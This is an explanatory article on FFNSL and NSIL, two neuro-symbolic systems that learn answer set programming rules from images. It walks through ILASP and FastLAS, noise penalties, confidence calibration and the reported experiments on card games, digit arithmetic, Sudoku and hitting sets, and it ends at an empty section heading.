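# FFNSL and NSIL: Learning Logical Rules from Images

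## How logical rules are learned from examples, and why images are a problem

FFNSL (Feed-Forward Neural-Symbolic Learner) and NSIL (Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Learner) are machine-learning systems that learn human-readable logical rules from labelled pictures. For example, given photographs of the four cards in a trick, labelled with the player who won, FFNSL learns rules for deciding the winner. In each system, a neural network turns a picture into a symbol, such as "jack of hearts", and a program called a symbolic learner searches for the best set of logical rules given examples. Daniel Cunnington, Mark Law, Jorge Lobo and Alessandra Russo built both systems.

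The prototype for this work, *NSL* by Cunnington, Russo and colleagues (2020), joined an already trained network to a single symbolic learner and tested the pair on two tasks made from handwritten digits, classifying animals and checking Sudoku grids. FFNSL replaced the prototype. Its first version, *FF-NSL* by Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021), covered two datasets, and the version published in the journal *Machine Learning*, *FFNSL* by Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2023), covered four tasks. The NSIL paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* by Cunnington, Law and colleagues, came out later in 2023 at IJCAI, a large AI conference.

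According to the preprint *FFNSL* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2021), Cunnington defined the method, ran the experiments and wrote the first draft. Law helped with the symbolic learners and suggested the card game, while Russo and Lobo worked on the general method and the framing. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence funded the research. Russo is Professor in Applied Computational Logic and Head of the Department of Computing at Imperial College London, according to the university's page *Professor Alessandra Russo*. Law, a former PhD student of Russo's, is the director of ILASP Limited, which owns the intellectual property in one of the symbolic learners, an interest that *FFNSL* declares. Russo advises the company, and both Russo and Law helped to write the symbolic learners used in the two systems, so the team was partly testing its own tools.

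### Answer set programming

The rules come out in answer set programming (ASP), a logic language whose programs are sets of rules and whose solutions are called answer sets. A program about two coins, adapted from one that Law, Russo and Broda used in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020), contains most of what matters here:

```
coin(c1).   coin(c2).
1 { heads(C) ; tails(C) } 1 :- coin(C).
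some_tails :- tails(C).
win :- not some_tails.
:- tails(c1).
```

The first line contains two facts. The third line is an ordinary rule. The sign ":-" means "if", so the head of the rule, on the left, is true whenever everything in the body, on the right, is true. The capital C is a variable that can stand for any coin.

The second line is a choice rule, which makes each coin show exactly one of heads and tails but leaves open which. The fourth line uses negation as failure, so "not p" holds when the program cannot derive p. This is weaker than proving p false, and a new fact can therefore invalidate an earlier conclusion. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026) gives the example of a program that concludes a bird flies until someone adds the fact that it is a penguin. The last line is a constraint, a rule with no head, and it eliminates every solution in which the first coin shows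 tails.

An answer set is one consistent set of facts that the program supports. Without the constraint, the coin program has four answer sets, one for each way two coins can land. The constraint removes two of them, leaving one where both coins show heads and "win" holds, and one where the first coin shows heads, the second shows tails, and "win" does not hold. Adding a second constraint against heads on the first coin would leave no answer sets.

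An exact test determines whether a candidate set of facts is an answer set. The test deletes every rule whose body contains "not p" for some p in the candidate, removes the remaining "not" conditions, and finds the smallest set of facts that satisfies the rules that are left. The candidate is an answer set if it equals this smallest set. For example, a coin can be described by two rules, "heads if not tails" and "tails if not heads". With the candidate {heads}, the test deletes the second rule and turns the first into a bare fact, so the result is {heads} and the candidate passes. By symmetry, {tails} also passes. The candidate {heads, tails} fails because the test deletes both rules and the result is empty. The empty set fails because both rules become facts and the result is {heads, tails}. Two rules with "not" can therefore replace a choice rule, and this distinguishes the two symbolic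 learners.

### Learning the rules instead of writing them

People give the symbolic learner examples of conclusions that should follow, and it looks for rules that produce them. They also supply background knowledge, the rules and facts that hold before learning starts, and a search space, the set of rules from which the learner may choose. For the card game, Cunnington and colleagues listed the suits, ranks and players as background knowledge and defined when one card outranks another, so the learner did not have to discover that a jack beats a ten. Their search space held 96 rules. Any subset of the 96 is a possible answer, which makes 2<sup>96</sup> candidates, but the learner cannot return a rule outside that space, however clearly the data support it.

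An example describes one situation, called its context, and lists what must follow in that situation and what must not. In one example from the FFNSL paper, the context is a trick in which player 1 plays the ten of hearts, player 2 the jack of hearts, player 3 the four of clubs and player 4 the eight of spades. It must follow that player 2 wins, and it must not follow that anyone else does. Learned rules cover the example if, combined with the background knowledge and this context, they have at least one answer set that contains everything on the first list and nothing on the second. There are also negative examples, which describe a pattern that no answer set may match.

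The learner prefers short rules among those that cover the examples, so the examples need to include cases that rule out overly general rules. D'Asaro gave the symbolic learner FastLAS two winged birds that fly and no counterexample. It returned the rule that every animal flies, because mentioning wings would have made the rule longer without improving its fit to the examples. When the examples included a flightless ostrich, FastLAS had to add the exception to its rule.

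The preference for brevity can also favor specific facts over general rules, as an example from Law and colleagues shows. Three coins landed heads, tails, heads on the first flip and heads, heads, tails on the second. Given both flips, ILASP, the other symbolic learner, returned the two "not" rules from the previous section, stated for any coin. From either flip alone, it would have returned three facts, such as "coin 1 shows heads", because three facts are shorter than two rules with conditions. But facts alone can't cover both flips, because they allow only one answer set and two different flips need two.

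ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) is the more general of the two. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) lists normal, choice and disjunctive rules among those ILASP can learn, along with hard and weak constraints. Weak constraints rank answer sets without excluding any, so they are suited to expressing preferences. For example, Law and colleagues show ILASP learning from a traveller's choices that the traveller's first concern is to avoid walking through high-crime areas. ILASP can also learn recursive rules, in which the conclusion appears among the conditions, such as a rule that a place is reachable if it connects to a reachable place. Its drawback is that it writes out its whole search space before it starts, which its developers identified in 2020 as the remaining bottleneck.

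Law, Russo and colleagues designed FastLAS to avoid writing out the whole search space. It uses the examples to build a much smaller set of rules that is guaranteed to contain at least one best answer. In a toy task of D'Asaro's, ILASP listed ten candidate rules, while FastLAS, given one example, kept one. A second goal in *FastLAS* was to let users define for themselves which rules count as best, for uses such as access control, where the shortest policy may be too permissive.

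In exchange, FastLAS cannot learn recursive rules, choice rules or weak constraints. When D'Asaro ran it on the three-coin task, it reported that no solution exists. The only adequate rules are the pair with several answer sets, and FastLAS does not build such pairs. The first release could also define only concepts that appeared in the examples. For instance, it could not learn what "permitted" means from records that mention only faults, even with a background rule connecting the two. A second release in 2021 removed that restriction, according to the project page, SPIKE Imperial's *FastLAS*.

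FastLAS's speed also depends on its input. D'Asaro took a task that needs two variables per rule and raised the permitted number to five. FastLAS had taken 0.06 seconds before the change, but afterwards it had not finished after two minutes, although the rule to be found was the same.

### Paying for mistakes

Real data contain errors, and a learner that had to cover every example would either fail or bend its rules around the bad ones. ILASP and FastLAS avoid this by letting each example carry a penalty, the cost the learned rules pay for failing to account for it. For a set of rules H, the learner minimises

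score(H) = |H| + the sum of the penalties of all examples that H does not cover

where |H| is the length of the rules, counted in literals (each conclusion and each condition is one literal). An example without a penalty is compulsory. FFNSL and NSIL both use this score.

Suppose one set of rules has length 3 and misses one example, which carries a penalty of 81, while another has length 7 and misses none. The lengths are invented, but 81 is the penalty FFNSL gives to the card trick described above, where the network was 80% confident of the card it was least sure about.

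| Penalty on the missed example | Score of the short rules | Score of the long rules | Which set wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 3 + 81 = 84 | 7 + 0 = 7 | Long |
| 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 7 + 0 = 7 | Short |

The long rules contain four more literals, so they are the better choice only when the extra examples they cover have penalties totaling more than 4. If the total is exactly 4, the two sets of rules tie, and D'Asaro found that in ties like this FastLAS may return either set on different runs of the same file.

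This scoring makes the learner tolerant of noise. One doubtful example with a penalty of 2 does not justify four extra literals. Three such examples that all call for the same long rule do, because the short rules would then score 3 + 6 = 9, more than the long rule. The learner therefore tends to ignore scattered mistakes and fit repeated patterns. However, the score is the same whether a pattern is true or comes from a repeated mistake, such as a network misreading the same card in the same way every time.

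D'Asaro's rerun of an access-control experiment shows some of the effect on a larger task. The data were logs of requests that a policy had granted or denied. With every example compulsory, FastLAS returned around 55 rules, some of which memorised a single user. D'Asaro then gave each example a penalty of 1, so that leaving an outlier uncovered added one unit to the total FastLAS minimises, while memorising it added at least two. This produced about nine rules, and the F1 score on unseen requests (which combines wrongful grants and wrongful refusals into one number) rose from 0.929 to 0.974. Nine rules are clearly easier to read than 55. However, 409 of the 449 requests in the first batch were grants, and at that mix a policy of accepting everything would score about 0.95, which is better than the 55 rules did.

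### From symbols to pictures

All of this assumes that someone has already written the context in symbols. A person can easily type "player 2, jack, hearts", but the network that reads cards in FFNSL takes in images of 274 by 174 pixels in three colours, or about 143,000 numbers. No single number represents a suit or a rank, so a rule about suits and ranks can't be applied to the image directly.

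A neural network can supply the missing symbols, but it makes errors, and it makes more of them under distributional shift, when the images differ from those it was trained on. Suppose the network misreads the jack of hearts in the trick above as a nine. Player 1 now holds the highest heart in the example's context, but the label still gives player 2 as the winner. The correct rules of the game fail to cover this example, so a learner that had to cover every example would reject them. FFNSL bases each example's penalty on the network's confidence, so the learner incurs only a small penalty for leaving a doubtful reading uncovered.

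In most earlier systems that combined neural networks with logic, people wrote the rules. One standard test uses pairs of handwritten digits, each pair labelled only with its sum. In DeepProbLog and NeurASP, two well-known systems of this type, a person writes down the rule of addition, and the network learns to tell the digits apart by finding readings that give the right sums. An approach like FFNSL's starts with a network that can already read digits and learns the rule. NSIL starts without a trained network or the rule, and learns both together from the sums alone.

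In the NSIL paper, Cunnington and colleagues name three earlier attempts to learn both and criticize the limits of each. Meta<sub>Abd</sub> learns only programs with a single solution, so it cannot learn the kinds of choices and exceptions that ASP can express. Another works only with binary neural networks, which are currently small. The third learns a look-up table from symbols to answers instead of rules.

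In both FFNSL and NSIL, people still write any background knowledge and define the search space. NSIL also needs the full list of concepts that an image might show, such as the digits from 0 to 9. It does not need labels for individual images, which Cunnington and colleagues argue are often impractical to obtain because experts have no time to provide them. However, NSIL trains its network using rules that may still be wrong, a difficulty FFNSL avoids because its network stays fixed whatever rules the symbolic learner returns.

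## FFNSL: learning rules from a trained network's predictions

In FFNSL, the trained network passes its predictions to the symbolic learner, but the learner never corrects the network. FFNSL therefore depends on the learner finding good rules even when some predictions are wrong.

### One card trick, step by step

In the trick from the previous section, player 1 leads a heart, and player 2 wins with the jack of hearts because the highest card of the suit led wins. FFNSL receives four pictures and the label "player 2".

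The network names each card and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. A component called the data-to-knowledge generator writes the names as logical facts and turns the four confidences into one penalty. It keeps only the lowest confidence, here 0.80, and computes

penalty = ⌊100 × 0.80⌋ + 1 = 81

where the brackets mean rounding down. Penalties therefore run from 1 to 101. In ILASP's notation, with names chosen for readability, the finished example looks like this:

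```
#pos(trick1@81, {winner(2)}, {winner(1), winner(3), winner(4)}, {
  rank(1,10).    suit(1,hearts).
  rank(2,jack).  suit(2,hearts).
  rank(3,4).     suit(3,clubs).
  rank(4,8).     suit(4,spades).
}).
```

The first pair of braces holds what must follow, the second what must not, and the third the network's readings. From many such examples ILASP learns the rules for winning, which amount to these:

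```
beaten(P) :- player(P), suit(1,S), not suit(P,S).
beaten(P) :- suit(P,S), suit(Q,S), rank_higher(Q,P).
winner(P) :- player(P), not beaten(P).
```

In English, a player is beaten if their card doesn't match the suit of player 1's card, or if someone else plays a higher card of the same suit. Whoever is not beaten wins. Here the first rule eliminates players 3 and 4 and the second eliminates player 1, so player 2 wins.

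Keeping only the lowest confidence is simple, but it ignores how many readings are doubtful. A trick with one card at 0.80 and three certain cards gets the same penalty, 81, as a trick with all four cards at 0.80. If errors are independent, the network has an 80% chance of reading all of the first trick correctly and a 41% chance for the second. Larger inputs make this worse. A Sudoku grid with 40 digits, each read at 0.99, gets a penalty of 100, although the chance that all 40 readings are right is about 67%.

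The penalties are also large compared with the length of the rules. Even a trick read with 0.50 confidence gets a penalty of 51, so covering it would justify up to 50 extra literals. The preference for short rules therefore does little to stop the learner from fitting bad readings. The search space limits this more, because its 96 permitted rules cannot include a separate rule for each of the roughly 6.5 million ways four cards can fall.

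### When confidence misleads

The formula works as intended only if the network is less confident when it is wrong. Cunnington and colleagues tested this with decks whose designs were not in the network's training data. On a Captain America deck, an ordinary network classified 7% of the cards correctly, yet 96% of its predictions had a confidence of at least 0.95. The formula therefore gave nearly all its wrong predictions close to the maximum weight.

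The ordinary network gets its confidence from a function called softmax. The network computes a raw score z for each of the 52 cards, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(card k) = exp(z<sub>k</sub>) / sum of exp(z<sub>j</sub>) over all 52 cards

The probabilities for the known cards always add up to 1, so none is left for the possibility that the image looks like none of them. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If one card scores 6.9 higher than the other 51, which all have equal scores, softmax gives it a probability of about 95%, whether or not the image resembles anything in the training data.

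Cunnington and colleagues therefore also tried EDL-GEN, a type of classifier designed to recognise its own uncertainty. It builds on *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), in which the network's outputs count as amounts of evidence and define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With evidence e<sub>k</sub> for card k and total evidence E, the expected probability is

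p(card k) = (e<sub>k</sub> + 1) / (E + 52)

With no evidence, each card gets a probability of 1/52, or about 2%. With 100 units of evidence for the jack of hearts and none for any other card, the jack's probability rises to 66%, and with 1,000 units it rises to 95%. A network can thus represent uncertainty by outputting little evidence.

The classifier still has to learn when its predictions should be uncertain. According to *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (2021), EDL-GEN uses a variational auto-encoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to make unfamiliar samples by perturbing the compressed versions of real ones. The classifier then trains on both the real and the perturbed samples, which gives it practice at making uncertain predictions. However, a new deck may not differ from the old one in the way the perturbed samples do.

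Better confidence estimates change the learned rules only when correct and incorrect readings favor different rules and the incorrect ones would otherwise outweigh the correct ones. In an invented example with penalties that follow the formula, 30 correctly read tricks support the suit condition and 40 misread tricks count against it.

| Penalties | Cost of dropping the condition | Cost of keeping it | Result |
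|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 100 each | 3,000 | 4,000 | Dropped |
| Overconfident, 101 for good readings and 96 for bad | 3,030 | 3,840 | Dropped |
| Informative, 100 for good readings and 50 for bad | 3,000 | 2,000 | Kept |

If the numbers of good and bad readings were swapped, all three schemes would keep the condition. This fits the experiments, where confidence-based penalties helped in some settings and constant penalties did equally well in others.

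### Good rules from bad readings

One of the two tests in the experiments measures only the learned rules. The team trained FFNSL on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, then applied the rules to symbols known to be correct, as if a person had typed them in. In the card task, the rules stayed accurate until about 90% of the training data came from an unfamiliar deck.

This happens partly because a wrong reading often still produces a true example. In the trick above, the network can misread any one of the four cards as any of 51 others. With aces high, the number of misreadings that still leave player 2 as the only winner is as follows:

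| Misread card | Harmless misreadings, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Player 1, ten of hearts | 8 |
| Player 2, jack of hearts | 3 |
| Player 3, four of clubs | 47 |
| Player 4, eight of spades | 47 |

Of the 204 possible single-card errors, 105 do not change the winner. For instance, the winner is the same whether player 3's card is the four of clubs or the nine of diamonds. The harmful errors also tend to contradict one another, so few of the permitted rules can cover many of them. The correct rules cover every trick that the network read correctly and many of the rest.

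This protection has limits. The card rules failed on a deck called Adversarial Captain America. Failed rules from the card task lacked the suit condition, so a king of spades could win a trick in which hearts were led.

Misread digits cause more trouble in the Sudoku task, which is to decide whether a grid is valid, meaning that no digit appears twice in a row, column or block. Every row of a completed valid grid contains every digit, so misreading any digit creates a repeat. An invalid grid usually stays invalid after a misreading. Misreadings therefore make valid grids look invalid far more often than the reverse. Once nearly every valid grid contains a misread digit, the correct rules classify hardly any of them as valid. The learner can then do as well or better with a rule that always answers "invalid", and FFNSL did return such rules.

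The other test measures the whole system, which applies the learned rules to the network's readings of shifted images. The system's accuracy fell roughly in step with the network's. On the harder decks, FFNSL beat baselines trained on the same amount of data only up to about 80% shift. Even correct rules can give the wrong answer when the network misreads a card. If its errors are independent, a network that reads each card correctly 90% of the time reads all four correctly in only 66% of tricks.

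In the card game, always guessing player 1 is right for about 70% of tricks when the four cards are random, because the other players often fail to match the suit. Correct rules applied to completely random readings would pick the true winner only about half the time. A baseline that learned to ignore useless readings and answer "player 1" would do better, which may be why FFNSL lost its advantage at high levels of shift. The robustness claim therefore holds for the learned rules over a wide range of shift, but identifying the winner of a trick played with a Captain America deck still requires a network that can read the cards.

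### Crop yields and indoor scenes

Cunnington and colleagues added two tasks, predicting crop yield and classifying indoor scenes, to show that the method extends beyond cards and digits. The framework worked with different networks and symbolic learners across the four tasks, which is an advantage of keeping the network and the learner separate.

The two additions are weaker evidence of accuracy in practice. The yield labels were synthetic, so the crop experiment tests whether FFNSL can recover a pattern in constructed data, not whether its predictions match real harvests. The indoor-scene result comes from a single run, so it does not show how much the result would vary with another sample of training data.

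### How much data FFNSL needs

According to the paper's abstract, FFNSL learns more accurate knowledge than the baselines "with fewer examples". In the card task, FFNSL learned from 104 tricks, while the baselines, which included tree-based and neural models, received as many as 10,400.

However, those 104 tricks are only the data for learning the rules. The network that read the cards was trained on 27,300 labelled card images, an average of 525 per card in the deck. The 104 tricks contain just 416 cards, so almost all the labelling effort went into the network. Anyone without a card reader would first have to train one on labelled images. Someone who already has one would need only the 104 tricks to learn these rules, and could reuse the reader for other card games.

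The hand-written background knowledge and search space also helped FFNSL. For example, the definition of when one rank beats another determines the higher rank in 78 pairs.

In the Sudoku experiments, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, did about as well as FFNSL when the team gave it features comparable to FFNSL's background knowledge. Checking for repeats is much easier if the system can already tell that two cells share a row. At least in Sudoku, much of FFNSL's apparent advantage therefore came from what people had told it about the grid. The ability to use such knowledge is still a strength of logical learning, but the comparison does not show that a symbolic learner needs less data than a tree-based one when both receive the same help.

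### Counting atoms

Cunnington and colleagues compared interpretability by counting atoms, the basic statements such as "suit(P,S)" from which rules are built. They treated a model with fewer atoms as more interpretable. The three winner rules above contain 11 atoms.

Random forests and neural networks do not consist of rules, so the team had to convert them. It used one tree to represent a random forest, and trained a decision tree, called a surrogate, to imitate a neural network's answers. Neither tree is the model that made the predictions, so the comparison is imperfect. One tree understates the size of a forest. A surrogate may be larger or smaller than a person would need to understand the network, and may disagree with the network on some inputs.

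The measure captures a real difference between logical rules and decision trees. A logical rule can use one variable to mean "the same suit, whichever it is", while an ordinary decision tree working from the names of the cards needs separate branches for separate suits. But the count leaves out the background knowledge, which a reader must also understand. It also ignores how hard a rule is to follow, and "a winner is someone who is not beaten" takes more thought than you would expect from its three atoms. Nor does the count measure whether the rules are right, so a Sudoku program consisting of the single fact "invalid" would get the best possible score, because it has only one atom.

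The evaluation involved no human readers, so it shows that FFNSL's rules are short, but not whether people understand them better or can use them to predict the system's answers. The failed rules are perhaps better evidence for interpretability than the atom counts. Anyone who knows the card game and can read ASP can see that a suit condition is missing, and it takes no expertise to see that a Sudoku checker is wrong if it always answers "invalid".

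## NSIL: training the network and learning the rules together

In NSIL's simplest test task, each example is a pair of handwritten digits labelled with their sum. Given the rule of addition, a network could learn to recognize the digits, since a pair labelled 0 must be two zeros and a pair labelled 18 must be two nines. A symbolic learner could find the rule if the digits were already identified. NSIL has neither the rule nor the digits, so it starts with a guess at the rules, trains the network as if they were right, uses the results to revise them, and repeats.

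People supply NSIL with a search space that already contains much of the answer. *Inductive Learning of Complex Knowledge from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the NSIL paper, lists these relations for the two-digit tasks: "even", "not even", "equals", "plus nine" and the function "+". The background knowledge defines evenness and adding nine, and a constraint forbids two different results for the same pair. NSIL therefore doesn't have to discover how to add, only that adding the two digits accounts for the labels.

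### The first guess

Before the network has learned anything, the symbolic learner finds the shortest rules that can produce every target label in the task. For two-digit sums, the labels run from 0 to 18. Copying one digit gives only 0 to 9, adding nine to a digit gives only 9 to 18, and doubling a digit gives only even numbers. The only rule with a single condition that can produce all 19 labels is the correct one:

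```
result(V0,V1,V2) :- V2 = V0 + V1.
```

So NSIL has the correct rule for the addition task before it uses any images. The addition results show whether it can train a network and keep a good rule, but they are weak evidence that it can find one.

The Even9Plus task is a better test of that. The label is the second digit if the first digit is even, and the second digit plus nine if the first is odd. The images, the search space and the range of labels are the same as before, so NSIL's first guess is again addition, which is wrong for this task.

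### One pass of network training

NSIL trains its network with NeurASP, the system that Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *NeurASP*, built to train networks from hand-written ASP rules. NSIL gives it the current learned rules instead. For each training sample, an ASP solver lists every sequence of concepts from which the rules yield the target label. With the addition rule and the label 3, these are [0,3], [1,2], [2,1] and [3,0]. The probability of the label is then

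P(label) = sum, over all sequences that yield the label, of p<sub>1</sub>(z<sub>1</sub>) × p<sub>2</sub>(z<sub>2</sub>) × …

where p<sub>i</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>) is the probability the network gives to concept z<sub>i</sub> for image i. The semantic loss is −log P(label), and training makes it smaller. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced this loss for logical constraints in general. They proved that it is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets a short list of requirements, one of which implies that two ways of writing the same constraint must give the same loss.

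An untrained network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 gives the label 3 a probability of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Suppose that after some training it gives the first image a 40% chance of being a 1, spreads the other 60% evenly over the remaining nine digits, and still gives every digit a probability of 0.1 for the second image. The label's probability is now 0.06, and two thirds of that (0.04) comes from [1,2]. The next training step therefore moves the network's prediction for the second image strongly toward 2, very slightly toward 0, 1 and 3, and away from the six digits that can't be part of a sum of 3. A single pair provides little information about its digits, but each digit appears in pairs with many different sums, and only the correct readings are consistent with all of them.

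### Corrective examples

After one pass through the training data, NSIL moves on to learning the rules. It keeps a pair of corrective examples for every combination of a sequence and a label, or 1,900 pairs for two-digit sequences and 19 labels. The positive example means that the sequence should yield the label, and the negative example means that it should not. Each example has a weight from 0 to 100, initially 0, which the symbolic learner uses as the penalty in its score.

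Two measurements set the weights. One is the false-negative rate of a label y, FNR(y), which is the percentage of training samples with that label that NSIL currently gets wrong. If the current rules derive y from n sequences, each of those sequences gets

positive weight = 0

negative weight = FNR(y) / n

NSIL divides the rate by n because a wrong answer doesn't reveal which of the n sequences is to blame.

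The other measurement is the network's confidence. For a sequence Z and a label y, NSIL takes the training samples with label y that the network reads as Z. For each sample it multiplies the confidences of the separate images, and it then averages the products and multiplies by 100 to get CONF(Z, y). The weights become

positive weight = positive weight + λ × CONF(Z, y)

negative weight = negative weight − λ × CONF(Z, y)

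where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that Cunnington and colleagues set to 1 in their main experiments. NSIL then clips anything below 0 or above 100. If the network reads a sequence that the current rules don't connect with the label, the update starts from the weights of the previous iteration. NSIL can thus build up evidence for rules it does not yet have.

Cunnington and colleagues work through two cases for the label 3. In the first, the rules are correct, NSIL gets 95% of the samples right, and the network reads the right digits with 98% confidence. In the second, the rules derive 3 from [1,2] but also, wrongly, from [0,4] and [2,3]. NSIL gets only 5% of the samples right, and the network reads only [1,2], with 75% confidence.

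| Current rules | Sequence | Positive weight | Negative weight | Cheapest course for the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | [0,3], [1,2], [2,1], [3,0] | 98 | 5/4 − 98 = −96.75, clipped to 0 | Keep deriving 3 |
| Incorrect | [1,2] | 75 | 95/3 − 75 = −43.33, clipped to 0 | Keep deriving 3 |
| Incorrect | [0,4], [2,3] | 0 | 95/3 = 31.67 | Stop deriving 3 |

The numbers in the second case are inconsistent, because if the network read every pair labelled 3 as [1,2], the rules would give the right answer each time and the false-negative rate would be 0. The arithmetic still shows how the two measurements work together. Errors count against every part of the current rules for a label, while confidence offsets this for the parts that the network's readings support.

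The symbolic learner then searches for new rules using the reweighted examples, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of iterations. In Even9Plus, the learner can't settle on addition, its incorrect first guess, because addition gives the same result for [1,2] and [2,1], while the correct labels are 11 and 1. No reading of the digits makes addition fit both labels, so the false-negative rate stays high however long the network trains. NSIL reached the correct pair of rules, one for even first digits and one for "not even", on its second iteration. It also found them when the search space included subtraction, multiplication, division and "plus one" to "plus eight".

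The confidence term matters more when labels carry little information. In the 2022 version, Cunnington and colleagues tried six values of λ from 0 to 1, and accuracy was highest at 1 and lowest at 0. With λ at 0, accuracy on Even9Plus still improved over time, but on a task with only yes/no labels, the learner began returning the same rules after a few iterations and accuracy stopped rising, because many examples ended up with the same weight.

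### Sums and products of long sequences

The closest earlier system is Meta<sub>Abd</sub> (Dai and Muggleton, 2020, *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data*), which was designed to learn rules and train a network together. It also finds the readings that would give the right label, but then picks the most probable one and trains the network on it as if it were correct. Early in training the probabilities are nearly equal, so the pick is often wrong, and the network can get stuck learning from its own mistakes. Semantic loss avoids committing early by taking every possible reading into account.

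NSIL and Meta<sub>Abd</sub> both learned to add or multiply sequences of digits from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained on 3,000 sequences of two to five images, labelled with the total or the product. The tests used longer sequences, 10,000 of each length. NSIL used ILASP here so that it could search the same kind of recursive rules as Meta<sub>Abd</sub>. It found the correct rules for both tasks. The rules for sums replace the first two numbers with their total and repeat this until one number is left.

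| Measure | NSIL | Meta<sub>Abd</sub> | Meta<sub>Abd</sub> with ten labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum task: accuracy on single digits | 0.984 | 0.953 | 0.981 |
| Sum task: average error, 10 digits | 0.55 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Sum task: average error, 100 digits | 3.96 | 6.59 | 4.71 |
| Product task: accuracy on single digits | 0.983 | 0.977 | 0.979 |
| Product task: average log error, 15 digits | 2.10 | 2.37 | 2.45 |

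A hundred random digits add up to about 450, so an error of 3.96 is less than 1% of the total. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, had an error of about 450 in Dai and Muggleton's tests, no better than always answering zero. NSIL's remaining error comes from the network, which is 98.4% accurate and so misreads one or two digits in every hundred, and no addition rule can correct those misreadings.

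The last column comes from an experiment that the NSIL paper's comparison leaves out. Dai and Muggleton gave their network one labelled image of each digit before training. This brought its accuracy to only 20–35%, but Meta<sub>Abd</sub> then got stuck less often on sums, and most of NSIL's lead in that task disappeared. NSIL, which used no labelled images, still did slightly better. Its advantage over Meta<sub>Abd</sub> in arithmetic seems to be mainly that it copes with a bad start, which ten labelled images can also largely prevent.

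### How few samples are enough

For two-digit addition and Even9Plus, the team trained NSIL on 24,000 pairs of images, then on 2,400 (10%) and 1,200 (5%). After training, NSIL was more accurate than every purely neural baseline on both tasks at all three sizes, although the baselines trained faster. Part of this advantage comes from the list of relations that people gave NSIL to choose from, which the baselines did not have.

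The ablations, which change one part of a system at a time, are more informative. In one, NeurASP received the correct rules and only had to train the network. In another, FFNSL learned the rules using a network already trained on labelled digits. The table gives each system's accuracy on the final answer, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Training pairs | NSIL | FFNSL | NeurASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
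| Addition | 24,000 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.976 |
| Addition | 2,400 | 0.945 | 0.936 | 0.949 |
| Addition | 1,200 | 0.878 | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| Even9Plus | 24,000 | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| Even9Plus | 2,400 | 0.963 | 0.951 | 0.964 |
| Even9Plus | 1,200 | 0.951 | 0.935 | 0.950 |

In most rows, NSIL loses almost no accuracy by having to learn both parts. The exception is addition with 1,200 pairs, where it falls almost four points behind. Lack of data for the network can't be the whole explanation, because NeurASP had the same rule and the same training method. But NSIL also revises the rules. A poorly trained network makes many errors, which raise the negative weights and can lead the learner to abandon a rule that was right from the start. Cunnington and colleagues found that NSIL converged sooner without corrective examples on addition with the two smaller training sets. With all 24,000 pairs,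 the corrective examples made no difference. On Even9Plus, where the first guess is wrong, NSIL needed them to reach a more accurate solution. The researchers argue that a correct first guess would be rare in practice, which is plausible, but someone with little data and a difficult task would face both problems.

Results on Even9Plus also overstate NSIL's data efficiency. Every label except 9 determines the second digit. A label of 10, for instance, means that the first digit is odd and the second is 1, whereas nine different pairs add up to 10. Once NSIL has the right rules, roughly nine samples in ten amount to a labelled image of the second digit. The gap between Even9Plus and addition became very large when the 2022 version trained on only 240 pairs. Its network read 88.7% of digits correctly on Even9Plus but 12.4% on addition, barely better than guessing. The amount of data NSIL needs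 therefore depends heavily on how much each label reveals about the images.

### Hitting sets

The arithmetic rules give exactly one answer for each input. To test rules that allow several answers, the team used the hitting set problem. Given a collection of sets, the task is to decide whether some choice of at most k elements includes at least one element from every set. With k = 2, {1,4} is a hitting set for the collection {1}, {1,3}, {4}. The collection {1}, {2,3}, {4} has none, because hitting all three sets would take three elements.

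In the experiment, images stood for the elements 1 to 5, and each of the 1,502 training samples had only a yes/no label. NSIL received the grouping of the images into sets, the value of k and the relations for the search space. It learned this program, shown here with more readable names:

```
0 { slot(I,E) } 1.
hit(S) :- slot(I,E), in_set(S,E).
:- in_set(S,E), not hit(S).
:- slot(I,E), slot(I,F), E != F.
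```

The background knowledge provides two slots, because k is 2. "slot(I,E)" means slot I holds element E, and "in_set(S,E)" means set S contains element E. The first line is a choice rule that lets any slot hold any element or stay empty. The second line makes a set "hit" if it contains an element from one of the slots. The third rules out every solution that leaves a set unhit, and the fourth stops a slot from holding two different elements. The answer is "yes" if the program has at least one answer set.

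These answer sets are also the solutions. For the collection {1,2}, {3,4}, the program produces {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}, each twice because the two elements can swap slots. NSIL can therefore list every hitting set even though no training label included one. Meta<sub>Abd</sub>'s programs can't do this because they produce only one solution.

With handwritten digits, NSIL answered 99.6% of the test questions correctly. With FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it scored 87.5%, compared with 88.2% for FFNSL and 89.8% for NeurASP with the correct rules. Switching from digits to clothing affected the lists of solutions more than the yes/no answers. The lists' Hamming loss, which measures the share of wrong entries, was 0.003 for digits and 0.150 for clothing. Cunnington and colleagues attribute these errors to misread images, since the rules were correct.

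The hitting set problem is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a class of hard search problems, and the paper presents this as a sign of what NSIL can express. This is fair as a description of the learned program, which applies unchanged to bigger collections and other values of k. But the experiment used tiny instances, with five possible elements and k = 2, so there were only 15 non-empty candidates to check.

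### Longer inputs and unfamiliar images

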